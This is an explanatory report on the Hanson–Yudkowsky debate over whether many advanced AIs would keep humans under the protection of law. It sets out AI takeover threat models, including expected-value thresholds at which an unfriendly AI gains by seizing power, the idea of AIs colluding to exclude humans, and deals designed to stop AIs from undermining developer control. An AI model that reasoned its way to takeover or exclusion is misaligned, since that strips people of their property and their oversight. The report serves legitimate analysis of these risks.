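# Whether Many AIs Would Stay Within Human Law: The Hanson–Yudkowsky Disagreement, 2008–2013

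## The 2008 debate and the two futures it compared

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate is a long public argument about how machines with general intelligence would enter the world and what would become of humans afterwards. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected many such machines to work across a fast-growing economy, with none getting far ahead of the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the debate as a book, thought one machine might well improve itself so quickly that nobody else could keep up. Carl Shulman contributed guest posts and many comments, pressing Hanson on what copied minds could do with political and military power. A smaller part of the debate was about law, and whether many AIs that kept the peace among themselves with rules of property and contract would still apply those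 rules to humans.

The main exchange was a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Hanson returned to the legal side in a short post in October 2009. The passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* compares life among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. The two men debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists further posts as late as 2017. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected the blog posts, a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a new technical report by Yudkowsky in a free e-book. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) also includes the comments that each man left under the other's posts. Some of their plainest statements about law are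 in those comments.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal. On 18 November 2008, Hanson listed their common ground, including the views that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. He thought software copies of human brains would probably come first, in roughly two to six decades, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to hand-code an AI before then. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%.

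### Terms

A *legal order* is a society's rules of property, contract and safety from violence, and the institutions that enforce them. A pensioner who can no longer earn anything depends on a legal order because it obliges the bank to honour her savings and lets a court punish anyone who steals them.

An *emulation*, or em, is a software copy of a particular person's brain and can do that person's work. People can duplicate it and run it at different speeds. A firm might scan one good tax lawyer and have five hundred copies of her the same day.

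In a *local takeoff*, nicknamed "foom" in the debate, one AI or one project improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. For example, a research program might be weaker than its own programmers in March but able by April to design machinery that no company or government could match. In a *distributed takeoff*, growth may be just as dramatic worldwide, but many AIs and firms share in it and none is far ahead of the others. For example, one company might find a better way to design chips, and within weeks its competitors would have bought or copied it.

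*Singleton* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making entity at the highest level. A superintelligent machine with technology that nobody else has would be a singleton, and so would a federal world government with its own army. The term applies whether the entity's decisions are good or bad.

### The two futures

Hanson described his version most fully in a post called "Emulations Go Foom". In his scenario, once an attempt at emulation with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try it, and most of them fail within a decade. Eventually one group gets a copy that is clearly sane and cooperative. Investment then grows rapidly and information leaks, so Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead of the next team. The leader then works mainly on making its copies cheaper. Somebody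 starts selling copies once they cost well below the wages of the profession they came from, and emulations gradually take over more of the world's work, including improving emulations. The winners might make trillions, and a leading country might even dominate for a time, as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but they have competitors, suppliers and customers throughout.

Hanson based his growth estimate for this economy on four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If another jump resembled those, the economy would double every week to month, where it now takes years. Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, reviewed the e-book as a statistician and was not convinced by the extrapolation, because the data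 set is too small and gives too little reason to expect the pattern to continue. Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

In Yudkowsky's version, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but thinks very fast. It improves its own code, which makes it better at finding further improvements, and at around the level of a very smart human it becomes able to do AI theory for itself. Within weeks, or perhaps hours, it becomes far more capable than any person or organisation and has technology that would have taken humans decades to develop. Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would serve his argument too, since a processor of the day could perform about 10<sup>17</sup> sequential steps in that time.

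What happens next depends on the winning machine's goals. Yudkowsky thought that, by default, careless construction would give it accidental goals and it would have no use for people. In one comment, he put such a machine's payoff at 10 for trading with everyone else and 1,000 for taking over. He hoped instead for Friendly AI, a machine whose designers understood it well enough to guarantee that its goals would stay the same through every change it made to itself.

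Shulman described how Hanson's technology could lead to an outcome close to Yudkowsky's. In his scenario, a government scans a few able and loyal people, runs enormous numbers of copies of them, and uses the copies to secure control of the planet. The result is a singleton, even though nobody has written an AI that rewrites itself.

### Why they disagreed about locality

Hanson came to think that the main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether the growth would stay inside one system. In "Wrapping Up", posted on 7 December 2008, he defined the two terms this question depended on. A system's *content* is its small, modular features, and its *architecture* is its most important and least modular features. In a chess program, a library of openings is content, and the method for searching through possible moves is architecture.

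Hanson thought AIs get better mainly by accumulating content. If so, and if developers have real customers and mostly keep to common standards, useful content made in one place soon spreads everywhere, and the whole sector can grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. His favourite example was Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s had built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Lenat concluded from it that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so he turned to Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts entered by hand. Hanson felt that people who admired Eurisko ought to take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

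Hanson also cited the case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a team to do this, and in 1968 he publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could carry a small group past everyone else, they should have done so for his team, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as the few big ones.

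Hanson estimated that, in the alternative future, an AI that started well below one human and ended up stronger than the whole world would have to improve by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>. Twenty deep architectural insights, each doubling its effectiveness and so giving it just enough power to find the next, would improve it by a factor of only about a million. Yudkowsky disputed this estimate, assuming that some years of ordinary development would bring the AI to a critical point. From there, it would need to improve only by a further factor of between 100 and a million to reach molecular nanotechnology, with more growth to follow.

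Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture. In his view, a mind is intelligent because it can learn many things, and how much it already knows matters much less. He proposed testing Cyc by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. A chess computer would play just as well after such a change, but he thought Cyc would turn out to know almost nothing about the real world.

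Architecture matters for locality because an AI can work on its own architecture. An AI asked to find a better algorithm for storing its memories can, if it succeeds, install the result in itself and work on the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones but grows without any further push if each leads to 1.0006. Hanson replied that real economies are full of loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that their combined effect, including diminishing returns, has usually been steady exponential growth with rare jumps.

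Yudkowsky's second reason for expecting the gains to stay put was that AIs would find it hard to trade them. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each store the concept in a form the other could not read. Even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange what they had learned. He pointed out that researchers building a new system at the time could get ready-made example data but not ready-made understanding. Hanson answered that researchers who want to publish have little reason to make their systems compatible, while companies have a great deal, and that young technologies usually come in a wide variety of designs before they settle on a standard.

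Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could settle the point with the AI of 2008. Yudkowsky's apple example describes research programs that nobody had tried very hard to connect, and he granted that the barrier would matter less if conditions changed drastically. Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence than it first looks, because his tools did only a small part of the work of invention and human brains did the rest. Haggstrom made this reply on Yudkowsky's behalf, guessing that writing makes up 2% of research and that 90% of research would happen inside an AI. He then doubted his own reply, since the other 10% might soon become the bottleneck. Overall, he came away somewhat more persuaded by Yudkowsky, without claiming to know who was right.

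### Outrunning each other and outrunning humans

The arguments so far concern whether one AI would outrun the other AIs. The debate often conflated this with a separate question, whether AIs as a group would outrun humans. Yudkowsky distinguished the two in a comment under "Wrapping Up". Hanson had just described an AI sector that grows very quickly with no project far in front. Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not zoom ahead of each other than to argue that they will not collectively zoom ahead of us.

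AIs can stay close to one another in ability while the gap between them and humans grows. To take invented figures, suppose a thousand AI firms are all within a few percent of the leader, and the abilities of each double every month. After a year, they are still within a few percent of the leader, but each is about four thousand times as capable as it was, while the people who were alive at the start think no faster than before.

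Yudkowsky had worked through such a case a few days earlier. For the sake of argument, he granted Hanson a community of diverse AIs that sell each other code, insights and learned content, so that each AI's improvements come mostly from the others. He concluded that humans would still be in trouble because they could not buy any of these things. Nobody designed the brain for upgrades or documented it, and its neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. Emulations would be faster but would have the same tangled design, so the AIs' improvements would be very hard to fit to them.

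Hanson hardly disagreed with this. In his own scenario, emulations and their owners soon dominate the economy, and in his 2009 comparison with retirement, as the Foresight Institute quoted it, he supposed robots "vastly more capable than people". Both men therefore expected unmodified humans to fall behind in ability, but they disagreed about what would happen to humans as a result. Hanson expected people to keep their property and live well on it, because the AIs would need the same institutions to keep peace with each other, while Yudkowsky expected the AIs to have little trouble agreeing to leave humans out.

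This report is about Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement over whether AIs that had collectively outgrown humans would keep humans under the protection of the law. *Exclusion* here means the bad outcome, in which AIs stop honouring human rights and property while keeping law among themselves. *Takeover* is broader and covers any case in which humans lose control of their future to AIs, whether to one system or to many acting together. A takeover can therefore happen without a singleton, and even without a local takeoff. Hanson's figure of under 1% was for a single AI suddenly overpowering everyone. He gave no number for the chance that many evenly matched AIs would one day stop recognising human property rights.

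## When a single AI has no rival able to enforce the law

In the future Yudkowsky feared most, one AI becomes far stronger than everyone else, and law plays almost no part. Law can restrain an agent that doesn't respect it only if someone can enforce it. A tenant who would rather keep her money still pays the rent because her landlord can go to court, the court can send bailiffs, and the police will come if she fights the bailiffs. If she could defeat the police and the army, nobody could make her pay.

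An AI might still choose to obey the law when no rival can enforce it. Many people keep promises when nobody is watching, and the Friendly AI that Yudkowsky hoped for might do so too. His argument here is about a machine with some other goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, which has no reason to value the law for its own sake.

### The payoffs of 10 and 1,000

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about an AI with no rival able to enforce the law. Hanson posted "Total Tech Wars" on the 29th, and Yudkowsky answered the next day with "Singletons Rule OK". In a comment under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky described an unfriendly AI that has just gained a decisive advantage, for instance because only it has molecular nanotechnology. He put its payoffs at 10 for trading and 1,000 for taking over, and thought its choice was a matter of simple decision theory.

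Yudkowsky gave no payoff for a failed attempt, since an AI with a decisive advantage would hardly ever fail. To see what law would have to accomplish, suppose instead that the AI is unsure of winning, that failure has a payoff of 0, and that the AI is risk-neutral, meaning it picks the option with the highest average payoff. If its chance of success is *p*, an attack is worth 1,000 × *p* on average, while trade is worth 10. The attack is the better choice when *p* exceeds 10/1,000, or 1%.

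The same calculation works for other numbers. If trade yields *T*, a successful takeover yields *W* and a failed one yields *L*, the AI attacks when *p* exceeds (*T* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*). In the table below, trade always yields 10. Only the 10 and the 1,000 are Yudkowsky's figures, and the rest are illustrative.

| Payoff from a successful takeover | Threshold if failure pays 0 | Threshold if failure pays −100 | Threshold if failure pays −1,000 |
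|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |

A harsh enough penalty can therefore deter even an AI with a great deal to gain, if it has a real chance of losing. The penalty matters much less as that chance shrinks. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, if the AI were 99.9% sure of success, the penalty for failure would have to exceed about 989,000 for trade to be the better choice. That is nearly a thousand times the value of the prize, and it could be imposed only if the AI lost, which would happen one time in a thousand.

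It may also be hard to find a penalty that would deter such a machine. Prison deters people because they hate being there. Switching off a paperclip maximiser stops it from making more paperclips, but being off is no worse for it than the loss of those paperclips, so its payoff falls only to about zero. To push the payoff lower, a court would have to make the world worse by the machine's own standard, perhaps by melting down existing paperclips.

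Enforcement also takes time. Commenting on a later post, Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. So the AI's chance of success depends partly on how early others notice it and how quickly they can act, as well as on how strong it eventually becomes.

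### Three technology landscapes

Yudkowsky did not think every powerful technology leads to this situation. In another comment under "Total Tech Wars", he distinguished three kinds of technology landscape by how far ahead an advance can put its maker.

If the landscape is smooth, nobody ends up dominating, even when competitors keep their discoveries to themselves. No treaty is necessary.

If it is somewhat steep, a participant who does not share can pull ahead through compound growth. Suppose two firms start out equal, and one grows by 10% a month while the other grows by 8%. After ten years, the faster one is about nine times as large. If all the participants share what they learn, however, the leader is responsible for only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate the rest, so an agreement to share can work in this case.

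In the last kind of landscape, progress has cliffs or is naturally hard to share. A hundred AI projects might pool everything they know until the end of June, and then on 1 July one of them might make a discovery that lets its AI redesign itself within a day. That project or its AI would then have at least the option of taking over the world, however much it had shared in June. A participant could also leave the agreement and keep its own advances private while still reading what the others publish. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably in the steep landscape and that AI was in the one with cliffs.

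Trading technology is therefore not enough to prevent dominance when there are cliffs, but a stronger treaty might be. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky mentioned binding agreements that the parties enforce by examining each other's source code or by continuous monitoring. The parties would need such an agreement in place before anyone reached the cliff. Yudkowsky predicted that an indifferent superintelligence would seize all resources, including the atoms in human bodies, but he made an exception for one already bound in some way by a treaty.

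Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give some local party the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not that party takes it.

### Hanson's objection to talk of total war

Hanson disliked this framing. In "Total Tech Wars", he argued that people can frame any new technology as a conflict, because some will gain more than others and a few will lose. They can also frame any conflict as a total war, in which each side assumes the other will accept only complete victory. A side that believes this shares nothing, tolerates little dissent or luxury at home, and puts everything into growing and fighting. Its rivals may then have to do the same.

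For this reason, Hanson called total war a self-fulfilling prophecy, which exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". It can begin without shooting. One side may do best by growing quietly while the others exhaust each other, then turning its wealth into weapons only at the end.

Hanson accepted that brain emulation, the largest technological disruption he could foresee, might go badly in this way. If scanning and brain modelling are good enough while computers are still expensive, emulations will replace human workers gradually as computers get cheaper. But if the last breakthrough in modelling comes when running an emulation already costs far less than a human wage, the group that makes it could suddenly become enormously rich. If that group believed it was in a total war, it might spend the wealth on overwhelming military power. Hanson preferred profit-seeking firms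 that let themselves depend on one another because they expected other firms to do the same. He noted that most conflicts in his society already took place within systems of peace and property, where the winners rarely hurt anyone much by spending their gains.

In the post, Hanson cautioned against taking loose talk about a technology war as strong evidence that somebody was about to start one. He added that governments had wasted a great deal of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

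When Yudkowsky replied with his payoffs, Hanson answered that Yudkowsky needed an argument that AI is more winner-take-all than usual, beyond the fact that people may see it that way. Yudkowsky would need an exceptionally good argument to claim that AI is far more winner-take-all than anything humans have ever seen. Hanson thought the point about landscapes might lead to such an argument, but he had not seen one yet.

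This seems a fair demand, because the payoffs describe a choice that arises only after one AI has got ahead, and so are no evidence that one will. But Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling prophecies does not show that AI is safe from cliffs. Yudkowsky said that such prophecies are possible only in the steep landscape, where sharing keeps everyone level and secrecy does not. If there is a cliff, people cannot remove it by trusting each other more. Which landscape AI is in depends on the questions about architecture, content and trade between AIs that the two men argued over in the rest of the debate.

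In "Stuck In Throat", posted on the same day as Yudkowsky's reply, Hanson agreed that if an AI could suddenly take over the world, and nobody could prevent all the other attempts to build one, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with an AI whose goals one had chosen carefully. He found it hardest to believe that growth would be so fast, perhaps doubling every hour, that competing teams could not catch up or react. He also wondered whether an AI's creators could slow it down near human level and see what goals it had, and whether fast emulations might track and manage it. In either case, someone could still stop the AI.

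### The ring of power

Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on what he would do if the winner-take-all case were true. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight so that he or those who most shared his values would win. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving up too soon. He expected that if Hanson came to believe in large local jumps, Hanson would ask how to avoid a total war under those conditions. Hanson then said that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, "I might well join your coalition".

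Hanson still thought that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket and that his project had not yet stabbed anyone in the throat. Hanson compared the situation to a person stepping on an ant. The person might make little effort and not call it war, but could be badly hurt after announcing the plan if the ant was far more capable than expected. Likewise, if new AIs could not take over easily, projects that promised a takeover might provoke a serious conflict for no good reason.

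Yudkowsky raised the subject again on 15 December in "Not Taking Over the World", where he asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson replied with a story in which a dozen people stand around a ring on a pedestal, and whoever grabs the ring becomes invincible. He said he would grab it if he believed that the group could not make a deal, that someone else was about to take the ring, and that he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and find people to advise him.

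Yudkowsky complained that he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, and that Hanson's answer, to take advice, was something of an evasion. Hanson then said he had no complaint about Yudkowsky's plans for the ring. He approved of somebody working on them even if the chance of ever needing them was rather small. But he worried that if enough people overestimated that chance, other important futures would get too little attention. Similarly, he considered global warming a real problem that took too much attention from other problems.

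Hanson and Yudkowsky thus disagreed less about what to do with a ring than about how likely anyone is to find one. Hanson would take the ring only if he believed that the people around it could not agree on some other arrangement.

Yudkowsky's post also bears on law under a ruler who is both kind and all-powerful. He ruled out the usual excuse for general rules, that a law protecting everyone's rights must also protect the right of "Fred the Deranged" to give himself electric shocks all day. Someone with unlimited power and precision could protect everyone's rights except Fred's. People living under such a power might be very safe, but their safety would depend on its goals, because no court could hold it to the rules if those goals changed.

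### Why Yudkowsky wanted a singleton

In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky wrote that he found a future without a singleton obviously abhorrent. He did not see a world of many competing AIs as a safe alternative that we were merely unlikely to get.

Yudkowsky imagined many agents, each physically able to attack any of the others. They would spend huge amounts of their usable energy on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights for selling off the universe, they would race to seize its resources, and most of them would degenerate into hard-pressed colonists who existed to send out more colonists. Hanson had described both outcomes in earlier work, and Yudkowsky used his names for them. Yudkowsky thought this would waste most of what could have been a universe of happy people.

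Yudkowsky also argued that any future that has successfully prohibited slavery or child abuse must have some way of preventing agents from doing certain things with their computing power. Otherwise, a sadist could run a vast population of captive minds on a computer the size of a solar system and defend it against anyone who came to rescue them. He wanted such things never to happen, so he concluded that the future would need certain stable properties everywhere, even without a singleton.

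In this respect he wanted more from law than Hanson did. Property rights that keep the peace among powerful owners would not stop the sadist, as long as he stayed on his own property.

If minds could not improve themselves fast enough for one to take over, Yudkowsky's fallback was to try to get uploads, his word for emulations, to set up a constitutional operating system whose root account answered to a majority vote. On an ordinary computer, the root account can overrule every other user, so a majority could use this one to stop any upload from breaking the common rules. This system would also be a singleton, though one that people had agreed to, and it would at least solve the enforcement problem. People who had never become uploads might be a very small minority of the voters, so their protection would depend on the constitution.

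Hanson agreed that people might well want a singleton if they could choose which sort to have, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one. James Miller, a commenter, suggested that the two men were talking about different periods. Hanson was describing the years after the first emulations, in his view, and Yudkowsky the time after an intelligence explosion. Miller thought both could be right if there were a long gap between the two periods.

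### When the AI might lose

Yudkowsky's figures of 10 and 1,000 apply to an AI that is sure to win and always wants more. Shulman later looked at what happens when neither of these is true. He was responding to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

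Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that such drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly beat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win if it fights, so it has less motive to fight. Its choice depends on how the expected value of cooperating compares with that of aggression, counting failures as well as successes, and the table above is based on this comparison.

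Shulman suggested two ways to make cooperation more attractive to AIs if reliably safe ones turn out to be infeasible. People could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. With Yudkowsky's figures and failure valued at 0, an AI that received 500 for cooperating instead of 10 would attack only if its chance of success were above 50%. People could also build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. If trade gives such an AI nearly everything it wants, so that it values cooperation at 10 and ruling the universe at only 10.1, the threshold rises to about 99%.

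Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies a version of this idea to AI companies. The post compares preferences that are cheap to satisfy to hunger. Almost anyone will steal if there is no other way to eat, but hunger causes little trouble where people can easily get food. An AI that just wants a high score from a grader would cost its developers almost nothing to satisfy.

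Under the proposal, developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whichever easily provided thing it wants most, and adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent. They then give it that reward as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. If all of the AI's unintended preferences are for things that are easy to provide, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep giving the reward. If it is 90% confident that they will, it would need a chance of success above about 89%.

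This is a much higher threshold than 1%, but it depends on finding out what the AI really wants. In the post's two sample conversations, Claude 4.6 Opus was offered a charitable donation or a gamble on something it might prefer, and it generally denied having preferences of its own. Two conversations are weak evidence either way. A more dangerous AI might reveal wishes that are easy to satisfy and conceal an ambition for lasting power, which is not. It might also overestimate its chances of winning. And an AI so much stronger than humanity that it was practically certain of success would need to be just as certain that people would keep their side of the bargain. Redwood Research therefore treats the method as useful for a limited period, before AIs become vastly more powerful than people.

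Rival AIs do not always make an attack less likely. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) considers two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage given enough time to prepare. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 95% chance that its rival will have taken over by then. Waiting gives it only a 3% chance overall, so if it is going to attack at all, it should do so now.

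An AI in this position might want only enough independence to defend itself against a more powerful AI's takeover, rather than to rule the world. Sotala described a scenario in which many weak systems turn on humanity for such reasons, knowing that they will probably fail, and do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. These AIs have plenty of rivals, but none can count on the others to hold back, or on anyone to protect it if it holds back itself.

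## Hanson's case that AIs would need the law themselves

Hanson thought AIs would want a legal order to protect them from rivals that might strike first. Humans rely on one for the same reason. Almost any stranger in a city could rob or kill another, but hardly any do, because the city has a legal order. Hanson thought humans would be safe under the order AIs wanted, even after becoming its weakest members.

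### The premises

Hanson made most of this argument in a few paragraphs of "Wrapping Up", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He did not number his premises, but they amount to these:

1. Cooperation among large numbers of humans depends more on institutions that enforce agreements than on fellow feeling.
2. AIs whose aims conflict would need such institutions to keep the peace among themselves.
3. The institutions that protect AIs from each other would also protect humans.
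4. An attack on humans would endanger those institutions.
5. So AIs that want to keep the institutions will leave humans alone.

Hanson accepted that humans have evolved ways of bonding in pairs and small groups, but he thought these were of little use among millions of strangers. He wrote that he raised his own children because they shared his values, but taught other people's children because he was paid to. In his view, strangers cooperate because they dislike risk, because their disagreements are mostly over resources, which fighting destroys, and because they have the intelligence and institutions to enforce deals that benefit both sides.

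Some of this should carry over to machines. If two AIs fight over a solar farm, they will probably damage it, whatever their goals. A dislike of risk is less certain to carry over. Humans dislike risk partly because a second million dollars does less for them than the first, but a paperclip maximiser might value its billionth paperclip as much as its first.

Yudkowsky replied that human trade relies heavily on a sense of honour, and that AIs with no built-in regard for people could easily agree to exclude them. Hanson answered that wholly selfish creatures would have to put more effort into getting along with their neighbours, but would find large-scale coordination no harder than humans do. Coordination on that scale depends on institutions, so AIs, like humans, would need to preserve them. He also asked why an AI that nobody had designed to be friendly must be wholly selfish.

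Ems show why software might need a court. In Hanson's scenario, many ems run on rented computers. An em that has paid for ten weeks needs the owner not to delete it in the third week and the bank not to keep its savings. Katja Grace, a researcher who had at first found Hanson's view unlikely, described in *might law save us from uncaring ai* how law helps in such cases. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law commits a very large group to defending whoever is under attack, so anyone strong enough to rob the weak will face someone stronger. A human could benefit from this even if she could not defeat a single AI, as long as she is among those the group defends.

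An AI with nothing to protect has less reason to want the law upheld. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi said that it doesn't really make sense to give property rights to AIs like Claude 4.5 Opus. He would give them to AIs with fairly consistent goals that persist across contexts. Hanson's argument also needs such AIs, because owners with long-term plans have the most to fear from theft.

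In the post, Hanson said only that *ems* would not exterminate humans, mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among ems. He extended the claim to AIs in general in his reply to Yudkowsky. That is a big step, because the first ems would be copies of people who had grown up under human law and had friends and savings under it, while an AI written from scratch might have neither.

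The strength of the incentive also depends on quantities Hanson did not estimate. Suppose humans own 1% of the world's wealth, AIs own the rest, and a collapse of the legal order would destroy half of that wealth. Leaving aside the cost of the attack, the AIs as a group would do better to leave humans alone if robbing them carried more than a 2% risk of collapse. If humans owned 20%, the risk would have to exceed 40%. On these assumptions, humans are safer when they own a smaller share, because there is less to gain by robbing them.

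### Immigrants and retirement

In October 2009, Hanson asked his undergraduates in law and economics what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, most of the roughly two dozen experts would accept very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson argued in "Prefer Law to Values" that both groups had missed the main point.

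Hanson suggested thinking of robots as one might think of immigrants. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, a sensible country would want skilled and law-abiding ones, because they make the best trading partners. It would not need to care much what they want to buy with their earnings. He granted some exceptions. Newcomers who love the same hiking trails as you will crowd them, and those who share your taste in food will lead local shops to stock more of it. In a democracy, immigrants might vote to overturn the law, and very unhappy ones might revolt. He thought such effects usually mattered less than whether the newcomers were productive and peaceful.

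Hanson's comparison with retirement applies to the later period, when robots are vastly more capable and humans have few skills to offer. Retired couples choosing where to live want company they like, low prices and safety from theft, because they will be living on what they already own rather than on wages from the locals. Hanson expected human savings to buy a comfortable, if not central, place in such a rich world.

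This hope depended on the robots keeping the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. Suppose a single land registry records both an AI's title to a data centre and a woman's title to her house. An official who strikes out her name breaks a rule that also protects the AI's title. If humans had a separate registry, the AIs could close it without weakening their own titles.

Hanson repeated this advice several times. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, posted the next day, he quoted a 1994 essay of his. In that essay, he wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to lend and sell through the same institutions, and he thought it might be unwise to banish them to space, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, posted in April 2010, he recommended making the distinction between "them" and "us" less noticeable and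 minimising formal differences in how institutions treat the two groups.

Institutions shared between humans and AIs may be easier to start than to keep. One reader of the 2010 post objected that AIs would probably prefer to live apart, in surroundings suited to them, and would invent ways to cooperate that humans would find very difficult to join. AIs might then settle everything important outside human courts, even if those courts stayed open. Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people to exterminate retirees, but he assumed that robots would stay well integrated and become powerful gradually and peacefully, respecting the law at each step.

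### Living on property instead of wages

Like the retired couple, Hanson's humans would live mainly on what they own. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he compared the economy's tasks to a landscape slowly disappearing under the sea. Machines do the tasks under water, and humans do those on dry land. For a while, automation can make the remaining human tasks more valuable, as mass-produced cars raised the wages of machinists and designers while lowering those of saddle makers. If machines take over every task, most humans will no longer be able to live on their wages, but the wealth of people who own real estate or machine businesses will grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson's earlier paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* found a similar pattern in a formal model, with wages rising at first and then possibly falling as machines took over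 more jobs.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how wages could fall so low. It begins with a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup> × *W*<sup>*c*</sup>

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output one more worker would add, which is *aY*/*L*. AIs that can do any human job count as labour, so building more of them increases *L*, while land stays the same.

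Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold with no change in technology. Output then rises about 500-fold, and so does the rent on each acre, but the wage falls by half. An hour's pay then rents only a thousandth as much land as before, which could make food very expensive for anyone who lives on a wage.

Better technology could keep wages up for many years, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but not forever if there are limits to what technology can do. When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the shortage of labour pushes pay back up. With AIs in the market, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be much lower than the cost of feeding a person. The essay puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100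 years. These are the author's guesses and do not follow from the formula.

One common reply is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee that both can earn enough to live on.

Suppose an AI can produce either 1,000 meals or 1,000 reports in a day. Ana, a human, can either write one report in a day or grow enough food to have a fifth of a meal left after paying rent for her plot. The AI gives up one meal for each report it writes, while Ana gives up only a fifth of a meal. Both are therefore better off if the AI buys reports from Ana at any price between those two amounts. At 0.9 meals per report, the AI saves a tenth of a meal on each one, and Ana gets 0.9 meals a day instead of 0.2. But she will still starve if she needs two meals a day to survive.

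Suppose Ana also owns land or shares that bring in the equivalent of 20 meals a day.

| Ana's position | Meals from work | Meals from property | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| She owns nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| She owns property and the AIs respect it | 0.9 | 20 | 20.9 |
| She had property but the AIs took it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Comparative advantage accounts for the 0.9 meals. The other 20 depend on the legal order.

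Hanson thought that modest savings and secure property rights could provide for many surviving descendants. If the economy doubled every month and savings kept pace with it, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year. Some prices would also rise, and Hanson accepted that richer newcomers might outbid a family for scarce things such as houses with a sea view.

In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan summed up Hanson's forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon thought more people would generally make everyone richer, while Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep workers close to subsistence. On Caplan's reading, robots would earn subsistence wages, and humans would live far better because they would own land, capital and many robots.

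Hanson's argument is about what happens to humans who own property. If Ana owned nothing, the AIs could obey every law and still let her starve, unless a relative, a charity or a government supported her. Even if humans as a group kept their wealth, many individuals could have none.

### When taking pays better than trading

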